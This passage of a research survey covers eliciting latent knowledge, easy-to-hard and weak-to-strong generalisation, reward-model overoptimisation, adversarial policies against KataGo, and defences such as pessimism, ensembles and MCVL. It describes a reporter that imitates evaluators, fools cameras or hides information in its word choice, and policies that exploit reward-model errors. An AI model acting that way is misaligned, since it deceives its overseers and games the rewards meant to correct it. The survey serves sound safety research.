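| Translator gives the true answer | 1,000 | 9,900 | 100 |
| Simulator gives the true answer | 1,000 | 9,900 | 0 |
| Translator agrees with a person | 1,000 | 9,900 | 0 |
| Simulator agrees with a person | 1,000 | 9,900 | 100 |

The training scenes can't distinguish the two rules, because both predict every label correctly. A developer who started out thinking the rules equally likely should still think so after 1,000 scenes, or after a million. If people label the later scenes by watching the footage, the translator, which is the honest rule, looks slightly worse, because it appears to be right only 9,900 times out of 10,000 while the simulator appears to be right every time.

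Mistakes in the training labels would favour the simulator, as they would with any labels that record a rater's forecast. But training can select the simulator even when every label is correct, which is a new and more worrying problem.

Developers could install more cameras, or have cameras watch each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because a system that plans well enough might find a way to fool all the cameras.

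They work by playing a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who tries to describe a possible world in which that method fails. The breaker's world has to be plausible but need not be likely, so the three researchers don't claim that training would usually produce the simulator. In the main test case, the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. Real neural networks are much messier, but the researchers doubt that this would make an honest reporter easier to train.

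### Attempts to rule out the simulator

Since both rules fit the labels, most proposals add a penalty meant to count against the simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) describes the main families among the 197 proposals the centre received in early 2022. The centre gave 32 prizes to proposals it thought overcame every counterexample it had published, then described a new counterexample to each family.

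Penalising complexity is a simple way to favour the translator, but it works only if the translator is simpler than the simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about footage, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. If the simulator takes a million numbers to write down and the translator takes 100,000, the penalty selects the translator. But the translator gets larger as the predictor's concepts get further from ours, while the simulator's size depends only on how people think. If the predictor works with individual atoms, and defining "diamond" in those terms takes ten million numbers, the same penalty selects the simulator.

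Some of the prize-winning proposals try to avoid such a large gap. They train a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors, and penalise only the change from one reporter to the next. If the first reporter is a translator, small updates might be enough to keep it one. This fails if a predictor acquires a second way of making predictions. In the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, a predictor can track every cell, or it can track gliders, which are patterns that travel across the grid. There may be no intermediate steps between the two methods. A reporter that translates cells would need a new translation for gliders, and adding a simulator for that part might be a smaller change.

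Limits on computation look more promising. The simulator has to infer what a person would conclude, which can take a lot of computation, while the translator can reuse the predictor's existing inferences. This advantage could even grow as predictors get bigger. But the training scenes might not require any difficult inference, in which case simulating a person would take little computation. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't rule out a cleverly chosen training set that gives the translator a lasting advantage.

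A variant penalises the reporter for reading late parts of the predictor's calculation. If a robber takes the diamond, the predictor should compute the theft before it computes what the camera will show, so a reporter that translates honestly can stop early. But a robber might first tamper with the camera, then take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the tampering succeeds, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though whether he will steal it is still undecided. A reporter that predicts what people will believe can then stop earlier than one that reports whether the diamond is safe.

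Other proposals check whether a reporter's answers are consistent. If tampering is obvious in one scene and invisible in a nearly identical one, a reporter that mentions it only in the first is probably a simulator. In one prize-winning version, a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The simulator's answer then changes suddenly from "stolen" to "safe", while the translator's stays the same, so developers could penalise sudden changes.

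This requires some way to tell that two scenes are similar. The obvious measure is the distance between the predictor's internal states, but this could fail because the predictor might represent the world in something like sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning. The broader objection is that a reporter could learn to give whatever answers pass the checks, and those answers could be false because several different accounts usually fit everything people can check.

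Developers could also reward answers that help a second model with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. The simulator's answers are the same whether or not a sensor is fooled, so they should be less useful. But a reporter could make untrue answers useful by encoding information for the second model in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

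The last proposal, which is close to what many developers do in practice, is to train a model on the judgments of people given more and more time and assistance, and hope that it extrapolates to the truth. The training data would also be consistent with the model learning to imitate a judge with even more time and assistance than those people, who would be harder to fool but could still be fooled.

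These counterexamples mostly depend on the untested assumption that translating takes more resources than simulating, which might be false for the models developers build. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the report says it's no longer clear whether there is one fundamental difficulty or just many technical ones. So the counterexamples undermine any claim that one of these penalties guarantees an honest reporter, but they don't show how likely a dishonest one is.

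### What the 2026 theorem proves

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the argument. It describes the training environment as a diagram of causes and effects, with variables for the model's answer, D, and its reward. Let Y be the fact in question and E the evaluator's judgment of Y. The reward is 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. When the evaluator doesn't observe Y, the reward can't depend directly on Y.

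An answer is *truthful* if it equals Y. It is *honest* if it is the most probable value of Y according to the model's own picture of the world, given what it observes. A football referee who repeats a linesman's mistaken offside call gives an honest answer that isn't truthful. Friedl and colleagues call a model *robustly capable* on a set of conditions if its answers earn the highest possible expected reward under each of them. They then prove two things about training:

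1. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model gives the evaluator's answer in place of its own best guess.
2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method is indifferent between robustly capable models, training may produce a model that imitates the evaluator.

A mistake is learnable if the most likely judgment differs from the most likely truth, given the model's input. Suppose an engineer who checks code passes 90% of programs with a certain subtle bug. For those programs, the most likely truth is "broken" but the most likely label is "works", so the model scores higher by answering "works". If the engineer instead errs at random in 10% of cases, the true answer is still the most likely label, and the model scores higher by giving it. The first theorem therefore applies to mistakes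 with a pattern, and a more capable model is better at finding the pattern.

The proof of the second theorem generalizes the SmartVault table. The model could have either of two goals, giving the best guess at Y or matching E. If the evaluator is always right in training, the same answers are best for both goals. Under some other condition the evaluator is wrong, and the best answers for the two goals differ. A training method that selects models only by how well they do in training may produce a model with either goal.

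According to the abstract, no feedback-based strategy that depends only on a model's behaviour can produce an honest model with certainty. But the second theorem covers only "indifferent" training methods, meaning those that might, for all the developers know, return any of the robustly capable models. Real training starts from a particular network, changes it in small steps and stops at some point, which makes some rules easier to reach than others. If this bias favours honesty, the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem therefore shows that a developer needs some reason beyond a perfect training score to believe a model is honest, but it doesn't estimate how often training goes wrong.

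Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so their conclusion holds even without the translation problem behind many of the earlier counterexamples. Their first theorem also assumes that the model's answers affect nothing except its own reward, which is reasonable for a model that answers questions but less so for a SmartVault that acts on the answers. They offer no remedy, but they do prove that if a model's information is enough to determine Y and the model is capable enough, its honest answers are exactly the true ones, so an evaluator who really is always right will reward honesty.

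### From easy questions to hard ones

Whether training has helpful preferences is partly an empirical matter. Researchers can withhold hard cases from training and see what happens on them.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, did this with school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, trivia that requires combining several facts, and arithmetic word problems. They measured difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, the number of reasoning steps and how badly smaller models did. They then tested models on hard questions only, after training on easy questions, on hard ones or on none. Their main measure is the share of the benefit of hard training that easy training provides:

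(Easy − Untrained) / (Hard − Untrained)

If a model answers 40% of hard questions correctly with no training, 60% after hard training and 55% after easy training, this share is 75%. (It would also be 75% for 58%, 60% and 59.5%, so a high share can describe a tiny benefit.)

With ten or fewer worked examples in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 recovered 70% to 100% of the gap on all six human measures of difficulty. Most results were similar when the researchers updated the model's weights, though those on arithmetic problems were worse. In a simulation where 10% of the labels on high-school questions and 20% of those on college questions were wrong, training on the high-school questions gave better results on college questions than training on the college questions did.

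However, the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the benefit and third-grade examples 57%. Even 57% is substantial, but the gap between college questions and questions no person can answer may be larger than the gap between third-grade and college questions.

Ten easy examples are too few to teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues suggest that they instead bring out knowledge and skills the model already had from its original training. To test whether the examples only show the model what format to use, they tried trivially simple questions in the same format and found that the difficulty of the examples still made a difference. They couldn't check whether the test questions were in the model's original training text, so some of the apparent transfer may be memorization.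 Even without exact copies, that text surely includes a great deal of college science that people had already checked, and no equivalent text exists for unsolved problems.

### Evaluators that score harder problems than they trained on

Those models produced answers, whereas a value model has to score them. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the ability to score answers carries over from easier problems to harder ones. They trained evaluators on competition mathematics problems at difficulty levels 1 to 3 and used them on levels 4 and 5. Some evaluators predicted whether each step of a solution was correct, some predicted whether the final answer was correct, and a combined version did both. The researchers had a language model write many solutions to each problem, then took a vote among the solutions' answers, weighting each solution according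 to the evaluator's score.

Weighted votes beat simple majority votes, especially on hard problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model and its evaluator, neither trained on hard problems, solved 52.5% of a 500-problem test covering all difficulty levels. A simple majority vote solved 46.0%, but part of the difference may come from its using only 256 solutions per problem.

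The same approach helped with programming. Using an evaluator trained on introductory exercises to pick one program out of 16 raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% to 10.7%. Without random sampling, the model solved 6% with a single attempt. On competition problems, the number solved rose from zero to three out of 100.

The gains were much smaller when the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with the evaluator's scores as part of the reward. Judging from the reported percentages, about 262 of the 500 test problems are hard.

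| Hard problems solved | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.2% (about 32) | 14.9% (about 39) |
| PPO on easy problems, using known answers | 14.1% (about 37) | 15.3% (about 40) |
| PPO on all problems, adding the evaluator | 14.9% (about 39) | 16.0% (about 42) |

Adding the evaluator and the hard training problems led to about two more solved problems in each case, which could easily be chance. Using the evaluator to score hard problems did harm with another algorithm, direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse solutions. Training on easy problems alone with this algorithm brought the model to 16.0% on the hard test problems. When the training included hard problems that only the evaluator could score, the result fell to 10.7%, below the 14.9% from before reinforcement learning.

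So the evaluators' scores carried over to harder problems well enough to improve a vote among finished solutions, but these figures provide little evidence that the scores were good enough to train a model to solve such problems.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns and colleagues (2023) studied weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people who supervise a system more capable than they are. Its labels can cover hard cases, but many are wrong, whereas the easy-to-hard experiments use mostly correct labels that cover only easy cases.

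Suppose the weak teacher is right on 80% of cases. As with the engineer who checked code, random mistakes needn't stop the student from learning the correct answers. But if the mistakes follow a pattern, a student can match every label by learning that pattern, and it will then be right on only 80% of cases. Always giving the true answer would match only 80% of the labels. Training with such a teacher therefore succeeds only if it doesn't lead the student to reproduce the pattern, perhaps because training stops early or because the pattern is harder to learn than the truth. The first theorem from Friedl and colleagues describes what happens when nothing prevents the student from reproducing the pattern.

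The usual measure of success, used by Burns and colleagues, compares the strong student model with its weak teacher. Hase and colleagues object that the student may be far better than the teacher before it gets any labels, as they found in their own experiments. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, and the student scores 75% untrained, 78% after training on the teacher's labels and 80% after training on correct labels. The student recovered 18 of the 20 points between the teacher's score and 80%, or 90%. But it started at 75%, so training on the teacher's labels recovered only 3 of the 5 points it could have gained, or 60%. Only the second figure measures what those labels contributed.

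### Between mathematics and conversation

Cases can be hard to check even when they are not difficult. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but a request for advice has no single correct answer, so developers score the response with a reward model.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested how far the gains from each carry over to the other. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each time, varying only the kind of prompt and reward. The first test in the table uses the same 500 mathematics problems as Sun and colleagues. This much smaller model solved 71.6% of them before any reinforcement learning, which indicates how quickly problems considered hard become routine.

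| Test | Before training | Trained on mathematics, answers checked | Trained on conversation, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mathematics problems | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME, a harder competition | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Training on conversation gave 93% of the gain that mathematics training produced on the 500 problems, and 61% on AIME. In the other direction, mathematics training gave 45% of the available gain on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. Transfer from checkable to open-ended tasks was therefore substantial but far from complete.

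A wider range of checkable questions did little to close the gap. For General-Reasoner (2025), Ma and colleagues trained a model of the same size on 230,000 questions with known answers from many fields. It scored 30.3 and 65.0 on the two conversation tests, almost the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. Changing the reward made more difference. When Yin and colleagues trained on questions from many fields, their model scored 35.1 on AlpacaEval if a verifier compared final answers with the known ones, and 47.8 if the reward model scored the whole response.

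In perhaps the most informative run, the reward model scored mathematics solutions without access to the correct answers. The model trained on those scores solved 78.8% of the 500 problems, only one point below the version trained on checked answers. Its reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.8%, so it hadn't just learned a better format. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned aspects of correctness from people's preferences. If so, a value model trained on opinions can carry over to facts that somebody can check. The run doesn't show whether accuracy carries over in the other direction, from checkable cases to cases nobody can judge.

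The scores in the conversation rows are also opinions, given by another language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which judged which responses were better. On Arena-Hard, the gap between the two kinds of training remained after an adjustment for length and formatting (77.0 versus 62.8), so the judge wasn't simply rewarding longer answers. But a response that scores well with both the reward model and the judge could still be bad advice, and the scores in the table wouldn't reveal it.

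### The people who had the answers

In all of the following experiments, researchers hid known answers from the model. Sun and colleagues compare their hard problems to the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous list of open questions in mathematics, but they already had the answers to their own problems. Hase and colleagues note that their results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort could label, because they needed reliable labels to score the hard questions. Weak-to-strong experiments also need correct labels to measure whether the student outperforms its teacher.

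To see how much this matters, consider three rules that a model might have learned from easy questions:

- give the true answer
- answer as someone would who could solve only the easy questions
- answer as the best available experts would

Suppose we initially consider the three rules equally likely. Success on hard questions rules out the second, so the probability of the first rises from one third to one half. Experts wrote the answer key, so wherever the key is right, the third rule (H(M), the better judge from the prize proposals) scores exactly as well as the first. More questions of this kind would therefore leave the odds between the two even.

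A model that follows the third rule would still be very valuable, because it would give most people better answers than they could find themselves and would fail only where experts fail. But those failures are concentrated in the cases nobody can judge.

The experiments count against one reading of the second theorem. They suggest that, of the many rules that fit easy labels, training often produces one that also works on harder questions, at least in models that have already learned from a great deal of human text. A developer can reasonably expect this to continue for questions slightly beyond those that people can check. That expectation weakens as questions move further beyond what people can check, as the drop from 74% to 57% suggests. It is also weaker where the evidence available to people is systematically misleading, as with a fooled camera, and none of these experiments included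 such a case.

Outcomes that become checkable later can help distinguish the first rule from the third. Friedl and colleagues mention the planet Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had identified it through a telescope. In September 1846, Johann Galle found it about one degree from its calculated position. A developer could store a model's predictions about questions that experts can't yet settle, then score them when a new instrument or method makes the answers available. The informative cases would be those where the experts of the time were wrong. A model that was right in many of them could not have been imitating those experts.

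## What happens to the estimates when a system acts on them?

Researchers usually measure a value model's accuracy on cases they picked without looking at its predictions. A system that acts on the predictions takes the action with the highest estimate, and that estimate may be highest because the action is good or because the model overrates it. The model's errors on the actions the system takes therefore tend to be larger and more optimistic than the errors the researchers measured.

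### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose a system chooses among ten actions that are all truly worth 0, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54, even though that action is also worth 0. The highest estimate averages 2.51 with 100 such actions and 3.24 with 1,000.

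Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, quoted in the online introduction *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives are each worth 0, but the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

The curse makes a system favour the actions its model has the least data on. Suppose five of the ten actions are well tested, with errors of 0.1, and the other five are untried, with errors of 1. All ten are still worth 0, but an untried action has the highest estimate about 95% of the time.

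When the true values differ, choosing the highest estimate does help, though less than it appears to. If the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 estimates averages 3.55, and the action behind it is worth 1.77 on average. More generally, if both are normal and independent and the errors average zero, an action with estimate m has an expected true value of

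μ + (m − μ) × Var(true values) / [Var(true values) + Var(errors)]

where μ is the average true value. This suggests a remedy, which is to shrink every estimate towards the average before comparing them. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a look back at this literature, notes that Smith and Winkler and a similar article from the following year both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates from all the options together how much to shrink each one. But the analyst has to know how large the errors are, and for untried actions that is usually the hardest thing to find out.

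### How bootstrapping passes the error backwards

Fitted Q-evaluation, the method for judging a stated policy from records, averages its estimates over the actions that policy would take next. Algorithms that search for a *better* policy often use the highest estimate instead:

y = r + γ max_{a′} Q̂(s′, a′)

The maximum covers every available action, including those missing from the records. Suppose each situation offers ten actions, all worth 0, and the records contain thousands of examples of one and none of the other nine. The model estimates the first action's value correctly, but its estimates for the others are typically off by about 1 in either direction. The maximum is then about 1.5, which becomes the training target for the previous step. More records of the first action don't help, because the error comes from the other nine.

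The earlier step also has nine untried actions. If the model's guesses for them scatter around its estimate for the recorded action, now 1.5, the highest is about 3. After ten such steps without discounting, the model predicts a return of 15 when the true return is 0. This kind of selection may partly explain why the training algorithm's own estimates in the stroke study were so much higher than those from fitted Q-evaluation.

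A system that can try actions can correct some of its overestimates. It takes the overrated action, receives a reward of 0 and lowers the estimate. A system that learns only from fixed records never gets that correction, and in some cases the first mistake is too harmful to be an acceptable way to learn.

### How far a developer can push a reward model

The simplest way to act on a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*, in which a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

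*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to measure what happens to true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model, because having people check them would have been very expensive.

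They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy π and the original π₀. This is the average of log[π(y) / π₀(y)] over the answers y that the optimised policy gives. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold scores followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

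where the constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and has vanished by twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

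Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, the proxies were barely better than chance.

The shrinkage formula doesn't explain the fall in true quality at the end, because it predicts that quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors must break the formula's assumptions or something other than noise is involved. A rare, large error would be enough to cause the fall. Suppose a reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly, and their quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The remaining answer has a quality of −5, but the model gives it a 10.

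| Answers sampled | Chance that a terrible one is among them | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.47 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.97 |

This reward model ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would make it look excellent.

### The 2026 revision

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for how the gains depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence allowed, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

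√min(log M, K)

Their theory treats the task as picking from a list of answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain can't exceed σ√(2K), because a policy that stays close to the original can't concentrate on the best answers. It also can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the system has no information about the rest, and the limited number of draws limits how high the best reward is likely to be.

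They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The difference between √log M and log M was not statistically significant for that proxy, but √log M fit better than log M with the two larger ones. The fit was somewhat weaker when the labels were noisy.

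If the law holds, additional comparisons soon help very little. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%, and doubling its value at 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

The theory explains why gains level off better than it explains why they fall. The proof that the limit is achievable uses a proxy equal to the exact average of the true reward given the comparisons. Such an estimate is already shrunk by the right amount, so the option with the highest estimate doesn't turn out worse than predicted on average. Real reward models lack this property. The researchers also located each peak using gold scores, which a developer without a gold model can't do. They have yet to test the law with human preferences or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

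### Low error with high regret

*Regret* is the difference between the return of the best policy and the return of the policy a system ends up with. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) proves that if the training data cover every situation and action, a sufficiently low average error in the reward model guarantees low regret. It also proves that for any level of error, however low, there are data distributions for which a model can meet that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. This happens when some bad policy visits only situations and actions that make up a very small share of the data.

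Suppose the usual action earns 0.9, and an action that appears in one record in 1,000 earns 0. A model that is perfect on the usual action but predicts 1 for the rare one has an average error of 0.001. A system that picks the action with the highest prediction will always take the rare one, for a regret of 0.9. An average error below 0.0009 would rule this out, because the model could no longer overrate the rare action by enough to rank it first. If the action appeared in one record in a million, the error would have to be a thousand times smaller. So we can't call a test error of 0.001 safe until we know how rare the worst actions are in the data.

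Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put numbers on the problem for language models. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the original policy. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely as it was, and it follows that the average error on the chosen answers is at most

√(n ε²)

With a typical error ε of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, this limit is 0.1 for n = 100 and 1, the whole scale, for n = 10,000. The researchers also construct cases where regret does grow this way, up to logarithmic factors, so the limit isn't just a weakness of the proof. If the system samples too few answers, however, it may not find a good one. The best n lies in between and depends on quantities that the developer usually doesn't know.

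No method can avoid the problem entirely. The coverage coefficient C is the average of π\*(y) / π₀(y) over the answers y of a good policy π\*, so it is large if the original policy π₀ rarely gives those answers. Huang and colleagues show that, for any method and any allowed C of at least 16, there are cases where the regret is at least ¼√(C ε²).

### A superhuman program that was sure it was winning

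In the board game Go, a value model's estimates can be checked because every game ends with an undisputed result. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. One part of KataGo's network suggests moves, and another, a value function, estimates the chance of winning. KataGo learns both by playing against itself, and it searches through possible continuations before each move.

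Researchers trained opponents solely to beat the Go program KataGo, using at most 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The best opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet the opponent plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It wins by steering the game into a kind of position that KataGo misjudges and people handle easily.

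In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate then fell sharply, often one move before the decisive loss. The opponent's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

KataGo's value function learned to predict the results of games KataGo played against itself. A copy of KataGo might well have failed to take advantage of some of these positions, so 99% could have been a fair forecast for self-play, even though it was a terrible one for the actual game. Despite extensive ordinary use since 2019, no player had exploited the weakness, as far as the researchers know.

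KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from the kind of position it had misjudged. The original opponent then won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo. After more training, the opponent won 47% of games against that same version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In the table, each defended program examined 65,536 positions per move and faced an opponent trained specifically against it.

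| Defence | Games the new opponent won |
|---|---|
| More practice on misjudged positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new opponents | 42% |
| A different kind of neural network (a vision transformer) | 78% |

After the nine rounds, the program beat all the opponents it had trained against, and new opponents needed more computing power to beat it. One new opponent won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. But each defence mostly protected against opponents the program had already met. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, because changing the network didn't remove it.

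A policy trained to maximise a reward model's score searches for whatever raises that score, including the model's mistakes. This has the same effect as an opponent deliberately looking for those mistakes, though most value models don't face one.

### Staying close to recorded behaviour

The most common remedy is to limit how far the new policy can move from the original. Developers subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the two policies, or stop training early. These limits also keep the new policy away from unfamiliar actions that are better.

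In the 2022 experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* finds that mismatches between error and regret can persist under such penalties.

A developer who knows roughly how wrong the proxy is can stop optimizing it at a provably safe point. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats reward functions as vectors, assumes a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and derives a stopping point before the true reward can start to fall. Because this point is set for the worst reward function within that angle, the developer usually stops while the true reward is still rising and gives up some of it. The developer also has to know the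 limit on the angle beforehand.

### Assuming the worst about unfamiliar actions

*Pessimism* means choosing by a cautious estimate, which is lower when there is less evidence. Suppose a hospital's model predicts 70% survival with the standard treatment, give or take 2 points, and 80% with a rarely used one, give or take 25. The cautious estimates are 68% and 55%, so a pessimistic system recommends the standard treatment. This avoids a mistake if the 80% was wrong, but if it was right, the survival rate is ten points lower than it could have been, and no new records can correct the cautious estimate as long as nobody receives the rare treatment.

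Conservative Q-learning, one of the methods that did well on the original records in the diabetes simulation, builds this caution into training. It adds a term to the loss that lowers the highest estimates and raises those of recorded actions. This makes it less likely that the maximum will come from an untried action and carry that action's error into the estimates for earlier states.

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues propose a pessimistic alternative. It samples from

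π(y) = π₀(y) × max{0, (r̂(y) − λ) / β}

where r̂ is the reward model's score, β sets the degree of caution and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers that score below λ are never chosen, and the rest gain probability in proportion to how far they exceed it. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no answer can become more than 11 times as likely as it was. If one answer in 1,000 has a wildly inflated score, it makes up at most 1.1% of the final choices, however many answers the system samples. In best-of-n, its share would approach 100%.

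With the right β, this method's regret is at most a constant times √(C ε²), which matches the best possible rate. In tests on school mathematics problems, best-of-n eventually got worse as n increased, while the pessimistic method stayed nearly level. However, the right β depends on C and ε, neither of which the developer can observe directly. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) describes the same trade-off. Its guarantee for a pessimistic choice depends on how well the data cover the best policy, a weaker requirement than covering all policies. But using the method requires knowing the estimation error and the coverage of every candidate policy, and a worst-case bound on that error can be too loose to be useful.

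### When several models make the same mistake

A developer can also train several reward models and average their scores, or subtract a penalty where they disagree. If the models make different mistakes, an answer that scores too high on one will probably not score too high on the others.

How much this helps depends on ρ, the average correlation between the models' errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) calculates how many independent models an ensemble is equivalent to, using the same formula that reduced a thousand correlated forecasting questions to about 20 independent ones. If the models' errors are equally large and ρ = 0.5, four models are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and adding more models never raises that number above 2. In the paper's tests of real reward models, four were equivalent to only about 1.5.

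Models tend to share errors when they have similar architectures or learn from related data or the same kind of preference labels. The Go programs may be an example, since the weakness in KataGo also appeared in programs from other developers. A panel of these programs might therefore have agreed on the wrong winner.

A disagreement penalty can't detect such errors. If four models all give an 8 to an answer that deserves a 3, their disagreement is zero. Afrin and Shihab prove that no other statistic of the models' scores would reveal the error either, because raising an answer's true quality and lowering every model's error by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged. Only outside evidence can distinguish a better answer from a larger shared error. That evidence also has to be good, because random noise in a single outside measure of quality looks just like an error that all the models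 share.

Their largest comparison used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Using all five together instead of one at a time raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced the overstatement of the chosen answers' quality by 0.107 on the models' common scale (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). The ensemble therefore overstated quality less, but its choices were not much better. Penalising disagreement among the models led to correct choices 10.8% of the time, compared with 10.0% for a plain average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language model that wrote the answers was right on only 3% of attempts, so there were few correct answers to choose.

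### Vetting what the system learns

*Modification-Considering Value Learning* (MCVL) controls which experiences the system learns from, rather than adjusting the estimates themselves. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) designed it for systems that might find a way to get reward without doing the intended task.

When a new experience brings a reward that the system's reward model did not predict, MCVL makes two copies of the learner. One trains for a number of steps with the new experience included and the other trains without it. The system then simulates both resulting policies and scores them with its *current* reward model and value function, which stay frozen during the comparison:

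Ĝ = Σ_{t<n} γ^t R̂(s_t, a_t) + γ^n Q̂(s_n, a_n)

It keeps the experience only if the first copy scores at least as high as the second.

In one test, an agent is meant to push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives a reward of +5 whenever the agent steps on it, and repeatedly collecting that reward moves the box down. The agent had first learned in a version without the faulty cell. A copy trained on the +5 would keep returning to the cell. That policy is worse by the agent's existing estimates, so MCVL discards the experience. This resembles a person refusing an addictive drug because taking it conflicts with their present values.

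In four grid worlds and on three simulated robots, MCVL ended up performing about as well as a system trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the faults. In the robot tasks, MCVL also did much better than a policy that stopped learning after its initial training.

If the current estimates are within ε of the true return for both copies, accepting an experience can make the resulting policy worse by at most 2ε, because one copy may be overrated by ε and the other underrated by ε. For the same reason, MCVL never rejects an experience that would have improved the policy by more than 2ε. These bounds apply to one decision at a time, so they don't limit the total loss over thousands of updates, and they don't certify any particular action.

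Each check requires two extra rounds of training and a set of simulated episodes. MCVL also needs initial data free of exploits, which the researchers got for the grid worlds by building versions without the fault. In most of the experiments, MCVL scored the copies using the environment's true dynamics. In one task, a bucket made every tomato plant look watered, and MCVL worked only when the researchers supplied a simulation that tracked the plants' real state. If the simulation had also treated the plants as watered, the policy that visits the bucket would have looked like an improvement.

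## How can reliability be tested when the true outcome is missing?

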